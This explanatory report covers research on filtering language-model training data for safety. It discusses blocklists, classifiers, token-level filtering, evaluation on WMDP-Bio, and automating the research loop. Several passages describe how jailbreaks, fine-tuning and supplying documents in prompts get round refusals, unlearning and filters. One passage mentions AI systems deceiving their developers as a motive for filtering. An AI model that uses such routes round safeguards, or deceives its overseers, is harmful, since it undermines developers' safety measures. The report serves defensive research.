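# Automating research on filtering AI training data for safety

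## What is safety filtering of training data, and which part of the research could be automated?

Safety filtering is the removal of text from the data used to train a language model, so that the model lacks some knowledge or habit its developer considers dangerous. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of its knowledge comes from an enormous collection of text, the bulk of it from the public web. For example, a developer might remove pages about enhancing viruses, hoping to produce a model with little knowledge of the subject. The filter is the rule or program that selects the text to remove.

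Most leading AI companies do some basic filtering, as Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but they publish little about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November, covers the subject in one paragraph, which says that automated tools removed personal data and "not safe for work" content and that detection tailored to individual harms will come later. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI was more specific, disclosing that it had removed cyber-related data from the training material for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, which was higher than its predecessor's score but lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version without the precautions.

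### The stages of training

Training starts with a corpus, a body of text copied mostly from websites by automated crawlers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers outside the big companies tend to use public corpora such as C4, FineWeb and DCLM, which contain billions or trillions of tokens.

Developers clean web data before training on it. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual rules, which remove near-duplicates, documents that are too short, pages from blocklisted addresses and, in C4, pages that contain words on a list of bad words. Other tools score each document for quality, such as by its educational value. Safety filtering adds one more criterion to the filters developers already use.

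In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model predicts each next token in the corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that came next become slightly more probable. These parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that make up the model. For a leading model, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

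Midtraining, or annealing, comes next. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more specialised data, such as code and mathematics. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples such as conversations, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones.

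In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained on 500 billion tokens, midtrained on 50 billion, and then fine-tuned on about 4 billion tokens of conversation. Most safety filtering concerns the first two stages, which use nearly all the text, although Moonshot also removed cyber-related material from its reinforcement learning.

### Why remove text when a model can learn to refuse?

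Developers usually add safeguards during post-training. They train the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests on its own. This is much cheaper than repeating pretraining, and developers can adjust it later.

A model that refuses to explain something still contains the relevant knowledge. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass the training, or remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model. Researchers have tried to erase the knowledge after pretraining, an approach called machine unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier studies, a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo such protections.

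Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall the copies, watch what people do with them, or stop anyone from retraining them. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that co-wrote the paper, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses. The paper's filtered models resisted far more retraining than models with post-training safeguards.

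One objection to filtering is that much dangerous knowledge is also useful. For example, the skills a model needs for programming overlap with those it needs for hacking. The corpora are also so large that some unwanted text will get through. A model can also use information it never learned if someone pastes the relevant document into the prompt. A LessWrong commenter on O'Brien (2026) doubted that the gap in a model's knowledge would last, because a clever enough model could use general physics and chemistry to work out the missing knowledge. O'Brien now worries that his paper "painted a too rosy picture", and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models even though attackers can still supply the missing data.

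A filtered model can still use sensitive information supplied in its prompt, and this weakness can be an advantage if the model stays on the developer's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on filtered data, then connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted user is asking.

### Three kinds of text

Developers filter for many reasons, privacy and copyright among them. Research on safety has concentrated on three kinds of text.

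**Hazardous technical knowledge** is information that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, such as a scientific paper on how to modify a virus. Researchers often test whether a model has it with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about knowledge close to bioweapons work but harmless in itself. One question is which viral vector (a virus that carries genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells.

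**Toxic language** means language such as insults, slurs and threats. The standard example is the anonymous message board 4chan, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports an experiment that mixed its posts into the much cleaner C4 dataset. Researchers can also rewrite harmful text instead of removing it. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), they scored web text on five levels of risk, and also rewrote harmful passages with an explanation of the harm to preserve historical and scientific facts.

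**Text about AI misbehaviour** includes fiction about murderous computers, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and technical papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. Tice and colleagues study self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that a model told to act as an AI assistant will draw on the descriptions of AI systems in its training data and so copy the bad behaviour in them. A second motive for filtering, given in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), is that a model trained without the papers on deception may also be less capable of it.

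Success at filtering one kind of text does not carry over to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes filtering as more promising for preventing help with weapons than for preventing offensive text. In the 4chan experiment, more toxic data made the base model more toxic but also easier to steer away from toxicity afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so removing that part removes the knowledge, whereas a tendency to be rude does not depend on any particular document. Their explanation reconciles results from separate teams that used different models and filters. The distinction between knowledge and tendencies may not be so clean, because *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts niche scientific topics among the things that filtering has failed to suppress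 durably, and entire fields of science or engineering among its successes.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Two different processes go by the name of "automated filtering", and only one of them is already automatic.

In the inner loop, a classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories, scores each document in the corpus for how likely it is to be harmful. A program then deletes every document whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. O'Brien and colleagues ran more than 400 million documents through their version in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. No one reads the documents during this process because there are too many.

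The outer loop is the research that AI might take over. In it, researchers decide what the inner loop should do. They choose the target, collect labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, build a classifier, set its threshold and pick the tests. Then they run the filter, train a model on the remaining data and make changes based on the results.

In one round of this research, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they made some by having a language model answer questions about weapons and questions about ordinary science. They then tried six ways of detecting harmful text. On the artificial documents, the best was a large model working from written instructions, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged text that is really harmful with the share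 of harmful text that gets flagged, and 1 is perfect.) A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, came second with 0.94. The large model cost too much to run over the whole corpus, so they tested the small one alone and a two-step filter that used both.

Chen and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data. The two-step filter did not reduce knowledge of weapons; the model trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on all the data. Using the small classifier alone did reduce that knowledge. They suspect the first ranking did not hold because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. They dropped the large classifier and went on to compare thresholds.

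A research agent, meaning an AI system that proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, and reads the results, could in principle do most of this work. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tests whether coding agents can run a similar cycle of proposing, implementing, evaluating and revising for ordinary data selection. *AutoData* (2026) applies a similar cycle to pretraining data. O'Brien already automates his experiments with what he calls a "24/7 Claude fleet".

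Choosing what to filter is harder to automate. Someone has to decide where the line is between legitimate and dangerous virology. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that decision by using an existing benchmark as their definition, and an agent that uses the same benchmark adopts the same definition.

### Measuring what a filter did

An outer loop needs a score to improve, and for filtering it needs at least two. One measures the model's ability in the forget domain, which is the subject it should not learn. The other measures its ability in the retain domain, which covers the subjects it should still know. The second score is necessary because deleting the entire corpus would improve the first. The hardest part of the retain domain to preserve is usually the subject closest to the forget domain, such as general biology when the target is bioweapons, because a filter that removes too much damages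 ability there first.

Validation loss is the measure that takes the least compute. It shows how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. The loss is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens in that text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower loss is normally better, but a safety researcher wants it to rise on the forget domain and stay the same on the retain domain. Loss can be measured even on a tiny model, which makes it attractive for quick experiments, but a model that predicts medical prose badly may still be able to answer a medical question.

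Multiple-choice tests come closer to that. With four options, a model that knows nothing should score 25% by guessing, so 25% is the proper zero point. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, filtering lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction, because the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. Both descriptions are correct, but the drop is only 2.9 points. A model can also score above 25% without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio yields 46%, so they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

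Researchers also use proxy models, which are small and cheap to train, to predict how a choice of data would affect a large model. A proxy domain is a harmless subject used in place of a dangerous one. Rathi and Radford could not afford models large enough to show any real ability with weapons, so they made medicine their forget domain and kept biology in the retain domain. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, compared with roughly 3 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

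The main difficulty is that researchers can't measure how a filter affects a large model until they have trained it. They can check in an afternoon whether a classifier labels documents correctly, but when Chen and colleagues did this, the classifier that scored best turned out to be useless. A model may learn the forbidden subject from the few documents the filter missed, or lose an ability the filter wasn't meant to affect, and researchers can't detect either before training. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues, small by current standards, took about 20,000 chip-hours each. An agent that quickly devises better filters still has to wait for the training. Smaller proxy models shorten the wait, but Xu and colleagues find no guarantee, in the methods they survey, that a large model will respond to the same filter in the same way.

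## How does a classifier decide what to remove, and how is it improved?

A classifier gives each document a score, and the filter removes documents that score above a threshold. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision.

High precision is difficult because hazardous text is rare. Suppose a corpus has one billion documents, of which 0.1%, or one million, are hazardous. A classifier with 95% recall removes 950,000 of these. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents (a 1% false-positive rate), it removes about 10 million of those as well. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, is then below 9%.

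The same classifier would look excellent on a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, with 99% precision and an F1 score of about 0.97, compared with an F1 score of 0.16 on the full corpus. Real test sets are often closer to this even split than to the full corpus. For example, O'Brien and colleagues developed their bioweapons filter using a test set in which more than a third of the documents belonged to the target category.

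The harmless documents that the classifier removes are mostly about subjects close to the target, such as ordinary virology. Losing 10 million of them may therefore matter, even though they are only 1% of the corpus.

### A blocklist followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues started from scientific papers that the creators of WMDP-Bio had sorted into 24,453 target papers, which contain the kind of knowledge the test covers, and 66,360 papers on general biology. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in target papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

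A program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 91% of the total, go straight into the training data. This step takes very little compute because it is only a text search. On labelled test documents that included web pages, the blocklist had 98% recall but only 44% precision. Its terms include "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", which also appear in many harmless pages.

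Documents with two or more terms go to the second stage, ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small language model suited to sorting text rather than writing it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents, including 67,517 examples of what to remove. Those examples comprised 15,231 original papers, 45,801 rewrites of the papers as lectures, exams or articles, and 6,485 web pages that Llama 3.3 had labelled. The researchers had a smaller Llama model produce the rewrites because a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same knowledge in another form.

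ModernBERT can process up to 8,192 tokens at once, so the program splits longer documents into chunks. It removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the midtraining documents. A version with a threshold of 0.5 removed 2%.

The second stage checks only the documents that the blocklist flagged and returns those it classifies as harmless to the corpus, so it can raise precision but not recall. In the example above, suppose the 10.9 million flagged documents went through a second classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes. It would return almost all the harmless ones, raising precision from 9% to 90%. It would also return 47,500 hazardous documents, nearly doubling the number left in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering with and without the second stage,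 and their stricter filter removed everything the blocklist flagged.

Even with two stages throughout, the filter added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training. Writing and labeling examples with Llama models used about two thirds of this extra computation, and training the classifier used about 2%. O'Brien and colleagues used no large language model in the main filtering run.

Both stages of the filter mistakenly flagged some documents, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a cancelled college basketball tournament, and a question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues think the false-positive rate was probably high, but they didn't measure the filter's accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They inferred that recall was good from the trained models'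 low scores on WMDP-Bio. Since removing nearly a tenth of the data did little harm to the models' other abilities, the researchers came to see filtering too little as the more common problem.

### How Anthropic chose among its classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared a wider range of methods:

| Method | How it flags a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name search | Measures how densely names from a list of sensitive terms occur | Lowest |
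| FastText | Adds up learned weights for words and pairs of words | Very low |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Applies a small language model trained on labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Has Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply written rules, known as a constitution | High |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model that has seen hazardous documents predicts the text much better than one that has not | High |

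A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote the harmful artificial test documents, and the ordinary version wrote the harmless ones. The classifiers were therefore distinguishing between answers from two versions of the same model, which is a much narrower task than sorting the web. This may be why the prompted classifier's top score did not carry over to the real filter.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on data from which they had removed every document flagged by either the name search or the fine-tuned classifier. For each filter, they tested several thresholds and plotted the trained model's weapons score against its score in chemistry and biology. Adding the name search brought no consistent improvement, so they used only the fine-tuned classifier, with a threshold of 0.939. They suggest that the difference between harmful and harmless text is too subtle for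 simple written instructions, and that a classifier learns it better from labelled examples.

They also read some of the flagged documents and found that the classifier had flagged them correctly. This checks precision but gives no information about the documents the classifier missed.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Many documents are only partly about the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford, who removed medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, found that only about 23% of the documents in their corpus had no medical tokens. Their document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but about half the tokens in those documents were not medical. Removing whole documents would therefore discard non-medical text and leave medical passages in the remaining documents, so they classified each token separately.

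A language model can easily label documents, but labelling millions of individual tokens is harder. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting what happens inside a language model. As a model processes a token, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations, that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list by adding together a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands. Because it can use only a few at a time, many of the patterns come to match a recognisable topic, such as pharmaceutical research.

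They took an existing autoencoder, with about 16,000 patterns, for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. One Claude model described each pattern in words, and another judged whether the description was medical. After they discarded unreliable descriptions, 600 medical patterns remained. A token counted as medical if at least two of these patterns were far more active on it than usual (four standard deviations above the mean). The label then spread to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical pattern was active, and the program repeated this until no more labels changed. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" can therefore count as medical, not only the word "catheter".

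Running Gemma and its autoencoder over the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used them to label a sample. They then used 8.2 million of its tokens to train a classifier that needs less compute, a process known as distillation. This classifier uses two small language models, one that processes the text forwards and one backwards, because the words on either side determine whether "virus" refers to a disease or to a computer program. On web documents it reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large.

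The flagged tokens can then be masked or removed. Loss masking leaves them in the text, but training ignores the model's predictions of them. With removal, training also ignores these predictions, and a placeholder replaces each flagged token. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences intact, but the medical words remain as context, and the model may learn something from them.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical papers, models trained with token filtering had lower loss on biology papers than those trained with document filtering. The document classifier had the higher F1 score, at 0.941, but it was scored on whole documents. A document correctly labeled as medical can still contain a lot of harmless text, which the filter deletes.

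They also tested the effect of poor labels by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, although the decline levelled off as errors became common. Their remedy is to lower the threshold. This removes nearly all the medical text and much of everything else, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. If a lower threshold raised recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 10% in the billion-document example, only 10,000 hazardous documents would remain, but the filter would also remove about 100 million harmless ones.

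In the experiments, lower thresholds brought larger models closer to the ideal of having little medical knowledge but plenty of other knowledge, though performance on non-medical text also fell. This test used the best classifier, not one trained on the deliberately damaged labels. The results are therefore good evidence about the effects of low thresholds, but weaker evidence that a low threshold can make up for a bad classifier.

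### Finding and correcting mistakes

A classifier improves when someone finds its mistakes, labels them correctly and retrains it on them. Picking documents at random is a slow way to find mistakes, because most are harmless documents the classifier already handles well. Active learning speeds this up by choosing the examples whose labels should improve the classifier most.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company built classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from an early image generator's training data. Its staff wrote a specification for each category and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples. They then used one method to reduce false positives and another to reduce false negatives.

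To find false positives, the researchers set the classifier's threshold so low that it flagged nearly every bad image along with many harmless ones. People labelled the flagged images, and the classifier was trained on the corrected labels so that it would flag fewer harmless images. This method could not find the bad images that the classifier still missed.

To reduce the number of bad images the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different part of the labelled data, and looked for known bad images that the versions tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label them. If the classifier often missed one unusual kind of violent picture, for example, the search would find more of them to train on. With enough chips, the computing took minutes.

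The finished filter removed about 5% of the dataset, although most of those images broke no rule. OpenAI accepted this because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget something it has learned. Filtering also unintentionally introduced a gender imbalance. When asked for pictures of "a ceo", a model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the image captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% but "man" by only 6%. It largely corrected the imbalance by giving more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filter had made scarcer. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes the filter for the next version as an extension of the same algorithms.

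Active learning, which selects the examples to label, does not always work better than choosing them at random. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, tested it on posts that a Llama model had already filtered for relevance. Two of the selection methods did worse than random choice. The result may not apply to an unfiltered corpus, where most of the difficulty is finding relevant text.

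### Should the filtered model filter the corpus again?

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes a loop that needs no new labels. A developer trains a model on the corpus, then has it score every document against a written constitution and removes those that score above a threshold. The developer trains a new model on what remains and repeats the process, hoping that a model trained on cleaner text will notice subtler problems.

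Young proves that the process converges. Each round can only remove documents, and the corpus is finite, so it must eventually stop shrinking. At that point, the model classifies every document in its own training data as acceptable. But the proof holds however good or bad the filter is, even if it removes nothing or deletes the whole corpus, so convergence is not evidence of safety.

If each round removes a fraction *p* of the remaining harmful documents, the fraction left after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 95%, the million hazardous documents in the earlier example would fall to 50,000 after one round, 2,500 after two, and 125 after three.

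This depends on *p* staying constant, which seems unlikely. The 50,000 documents left after the first round are the ones the classifier missed, so running it again would remove none of them. For the numbers to keep falling at the same rate, each new model would have to catch 95% of the documents that every earlier model had missed. Young accepts that later rounds may catch less, but points out that removing 80% and then half of the remainder still removes 90% in total.

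Young also gives a lower bound on the share of useful documents kept, but it seems to be wrong. The bound is 1 − *S* × |*B*|/|*U*|, where *S* is the share of harmful documents removed, |*U*| is the number of useful documents, and |*B*| is the number that are both useful and harmful. If the filter deletes everything, *S* is 1 and no useful documents remain, but the bound is still above zero unless every useful document is also harmful. The bound doesn't account for harmless documents removed by mistake, which are most of the removals in the billion-document example.

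Another worry is that a model may need to have seen harmful text to recognise it. Young expects such text to look unusual to a model trained on clean data. Rathi and Radford's work offers some support for this. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of their filtered models, and these classifiers separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as ones built on an unfiltered model. The classifiers were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that a filtered model could identify the general subject but struggle with fine distinctions within it. A bioweapons filter needs to make those distinctions to avoid removing ordinary virology.

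Young lacked the computing power to run experiments. The closest test is in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), where a model selected its own training data from captioned images over eight rounds. The selection was about as good as one made by a larger, pretrained model. But the goal was to improve quality, and a model can get better at recognising good captions by training on them. A model that filters its own data for safety would have to recognise harmful material that the filter is meant to keep out of its training.

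### Which steps still need a person?

Defining what to remove requires human judgment. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mainly on the topics in three medical tests. It included virology and neurology but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. A language model could have drafted such a list, but when the target is a real hazard, these choices determine which legitimate users lose out, and an accuracy score can't show which choices are right. Automation also makes mistakes at this stage more harmful. Young notes that repeated filtering under a vague constitution produces a corpus that faithfully reflects the vagueness.

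Most labelling no longer requires people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, labels from language models cost a tenth as much as human labels and produced better classifiers for three of the four models tested. This worked only when the researchers broke the judgement into smaller questions, and most of the labelling models tended towards false positives. The researchers still needed people to produce the trusted labels used to evaluate the results.

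*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that language models also agreed with each other more than human annotators did when labelling harmful posts about US elections. This agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar data can share the same mistakes. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. Rathi and Radford did find that a token classifier could improve on the labels of a much weaker one, but their document classifier could not.

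Once someone has set up the search, training the classifier needs no further human work. Rathi and Radford improved their classifier by changing its design, training text and size, and checking the F1 score after each change. This process is easy to automate. *MetaCurate* (2026) automates a similar search for filters that select coding data. Its search started without a handwritten filter and raised agreement with the desired ranking on 220 unseen examples from 0.830 to 0.896.

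A program can also try every threshold and plot the results, but someone has to choose how much harmless text to give up. Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1 score, which needs no human decision but gives precision and recall equal weight. OpenAI deliberately favoured recall. A person could make this choice once, for example by setting the largest acceptable loss in biology, and leave the rest to the program. Thresholds can't be compared directly between filters, so 0.0105 on one classifier may be stricter or looser than 0.939 on another.

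People still need to audit the filter, and a casual look at the removed text isn't enough. An automatic audit can have the same blind spots as the filter. In *DETER* (2026), which studies filtering combined with training against the unwanted subject, the same classifier selects the training data and sorts some of the test documents. Any medical text the classifier fails to recognise would stay in the training data and also be absent from the medical part of that test. *DETER* therefore also uses outside collections and benchmarks.

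Young suggests that people audit a random sample of the final corpus, since documents are much easier to read than the inside of a model. The sample would have to be very large to find rare hazards. In the billion-document example, about one in 20,000 of the remaining documents is hazardous, so someone who read 10,000 of them would have a 60% chance of finding no hazardous ones. Searching for documents similar to known misses, as OpenAI did, would give a human reviewer a better chance of finding the rest.

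## What does removing hazardous knowledge achieve?

An audit of the corpus can find hazardous documents that a filter missed, but it can't show how much a model will learn from them. To find that out, researchers train one model on the filtered data and another on the original data, then give both the same tests. Each comparison needs at least two training runs, so few have been published.

### Biothreat knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*

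O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Of these, 500 billion came from the public corpus DCLM and 50 billion from a midtraining set with more high-quality and specialised text. Filtering shrinks the corpus, so the filtered models were trained twice on a small part of it to reach the same total. A lower score therefore can't result from less training.

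The strong filter used only the blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter added the classifier in midtraining only, reducing the share removed at that stage to 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had not, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

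The researchers tested biothreat knowledge with two versions of WMDP-Bio. One has the 868 multiple-choice questions left after they removed the easily guessed ones. The other, a cloze test, has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options side by side. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. Guessing would score 25% on either version. For general knowledge, they used MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading.

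| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of the four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The strong filter brought the cloze score down to guessing level, but the multiple-choice score stayed about ten points above guessing. Some of those ten points probably come from skill at taking tests. When the researchers attacked the models by altering their internal activations, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but cloze scores did not. They suspect the models had learned general tricks for choosing among options.

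General ability changed little. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.2% for the weak filter and 59.0% for no filter. Another model with the same midtraining data also improved on LAMBADA, so the replacement documents may have helped.

These tests reveal little about how much filtering harms a model's knowledge of nearby subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately, but they left out MMLU's questions on virology and medical genetics because these overlap with WMDP-Bio. A filter that destroyed a model's knowledge of ordinary virology would therefore not score any worse.

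They also trained models on two other combinations of the blocklist and the classifier. All four filtered models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the multiple-choice questions and between 24.4% and 26.8% on the cloze test. With 868 questions, the sampling error on a multiple-choice score is about 1.6 points, and they trained only one model per filter. The experiment is strong evidence that filtering reduces this knowledge. But it can't establish which of the four filters is best, and an automated search would need to detect differences this small.

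### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues also trained pairs of models from scratch, at what they call a "medium" size. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. Their 33% reduction means that filtering lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin over guessing. Each accuracy figure has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33% give or take about 5.5 percentage points. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

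The percentage also depends heavily on the assumption that a model with no knowledge of weapons would score 25%. If such a model could reach 28% by exploiting clues in the answers, the same fall of 2.9 points would be a 51% reduction.

By Anthropic's formula, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the margin on multiple-choice questions, and the weak filter removed 50%. On the cloze test, the strong filter removed all of the margin and the weak filter removed 84%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions, models and targets, but it suggests that the test format can matter as much as the filter.

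Chen and colleagues found that filtering at the chosen threshold caused no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores were noisier than the rest, falling at some thresholds and rising at others. Overly aggressive filters mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. The team left for future work the question of whether further training or information in the prompt would restore the lost knowledge, and how much.

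### How much does further training restore?

O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished models further on scientific papers about biothreat subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models recovered some of the missing knowledge but still scored well below the unfiltered model.

For comparison, they gave the unfiltered model a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations when it processes text on the forbidden subject. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze test. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training as models with post-training safeguards.

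Fine-tuning the models on harmless text from Wikipedia quickly made circuit breaking stop working, but it didn't change the filtered models' biothreat scores. This matters for open-weight models because many people fine-tune them for ordinary purposes and could disable a fragile safeguard without meaning to.

The researchers also tried further training on 80,000 of the documents their classifier had scored as most hazardous. This restored less hazardous knowledge than training on the same number of tokens from scientific papers, which suggests the main test was demanding. They caution that the gap might close if an attacker had everything the filter removed.

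Three hundred million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the data used to train the models, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a short attack could run a longer one at little extra cost. They expect that obtaining good data would be harder than running a longer attack. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should take more expertise to assemble than a harmless proxy. But they did not study how the effort spent collecting data relates to how much knowledge it restores, so the strength of this barrier is unknown.

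The resistance also seems specific to knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* filtered out generally harmful text, but O'Brien and colleagues found its models no more consistently resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

Resistance to further training can be useful evidence even for a company that never releases its model's weights. If extensive training on a subject fails to bring out an ability, the model probably never had it, which strengthens the developer's argument that the model is safe.

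### Can a filtered model use information it is given?

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt, or connect the model to a search tool that finds it. To measure how much this information helps, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biothreat papers. The questions should be answerable from memory for an expert, and easy for a layperson who has read the abstract. The models took the test once without the abstracts and once with them.

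The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts, because they could still read and use facts they had never learned in training. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at answering, even when the prompt contained the answer. This combination was also the best defence across the attacks when each was used alone, but no defence held against further training combined with the abstracts.

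This test measures only whether a model can find an answer in a short passage. A layperson could do the same, so the result doesn't show how much the model would help someone who already had the documents. That depends on what else the model can do with them, such as planning experiments or correcting mistakes, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to test this. They hadn't been trained as assistants, and the researchers had stopped at a size and training length at which the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test.

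### Hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's comparison uses a far more capable model and a practical task. The test draws on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and must produce a working attack within three attempts (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Removing cyber-related data lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 90.5% to 81.0%. This doubled the failure rate, but the released model still succeeds four times out of five. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the gain.

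According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more computation spent on post-training. Moonshot did not retrain it from the beginning. The cuts couldn't remove what K3 had already learned, so the result is weak evidence about what filtering the original pretraining data would achieve.

Moonshot had noticed that hacking ability rose steadily as it scaled up post-training. Maier reports that the company traced the rise to security material in the general midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both. Unlike ordinary text filtering, the reinforcement-learning cuts removed practice tasks. The comparison combines both cuts, so it can't show how much each contributed.

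The small effect may also reflect the kind of ability being tested. The model gets the source code and a hint, so it needs to remember less than it would in a closed-book exam and can draw on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. The ability to reason about code is not contained in a particular set of documents, so a filter cannot remove it the way a biology filter can remove a specific fact about a virus.

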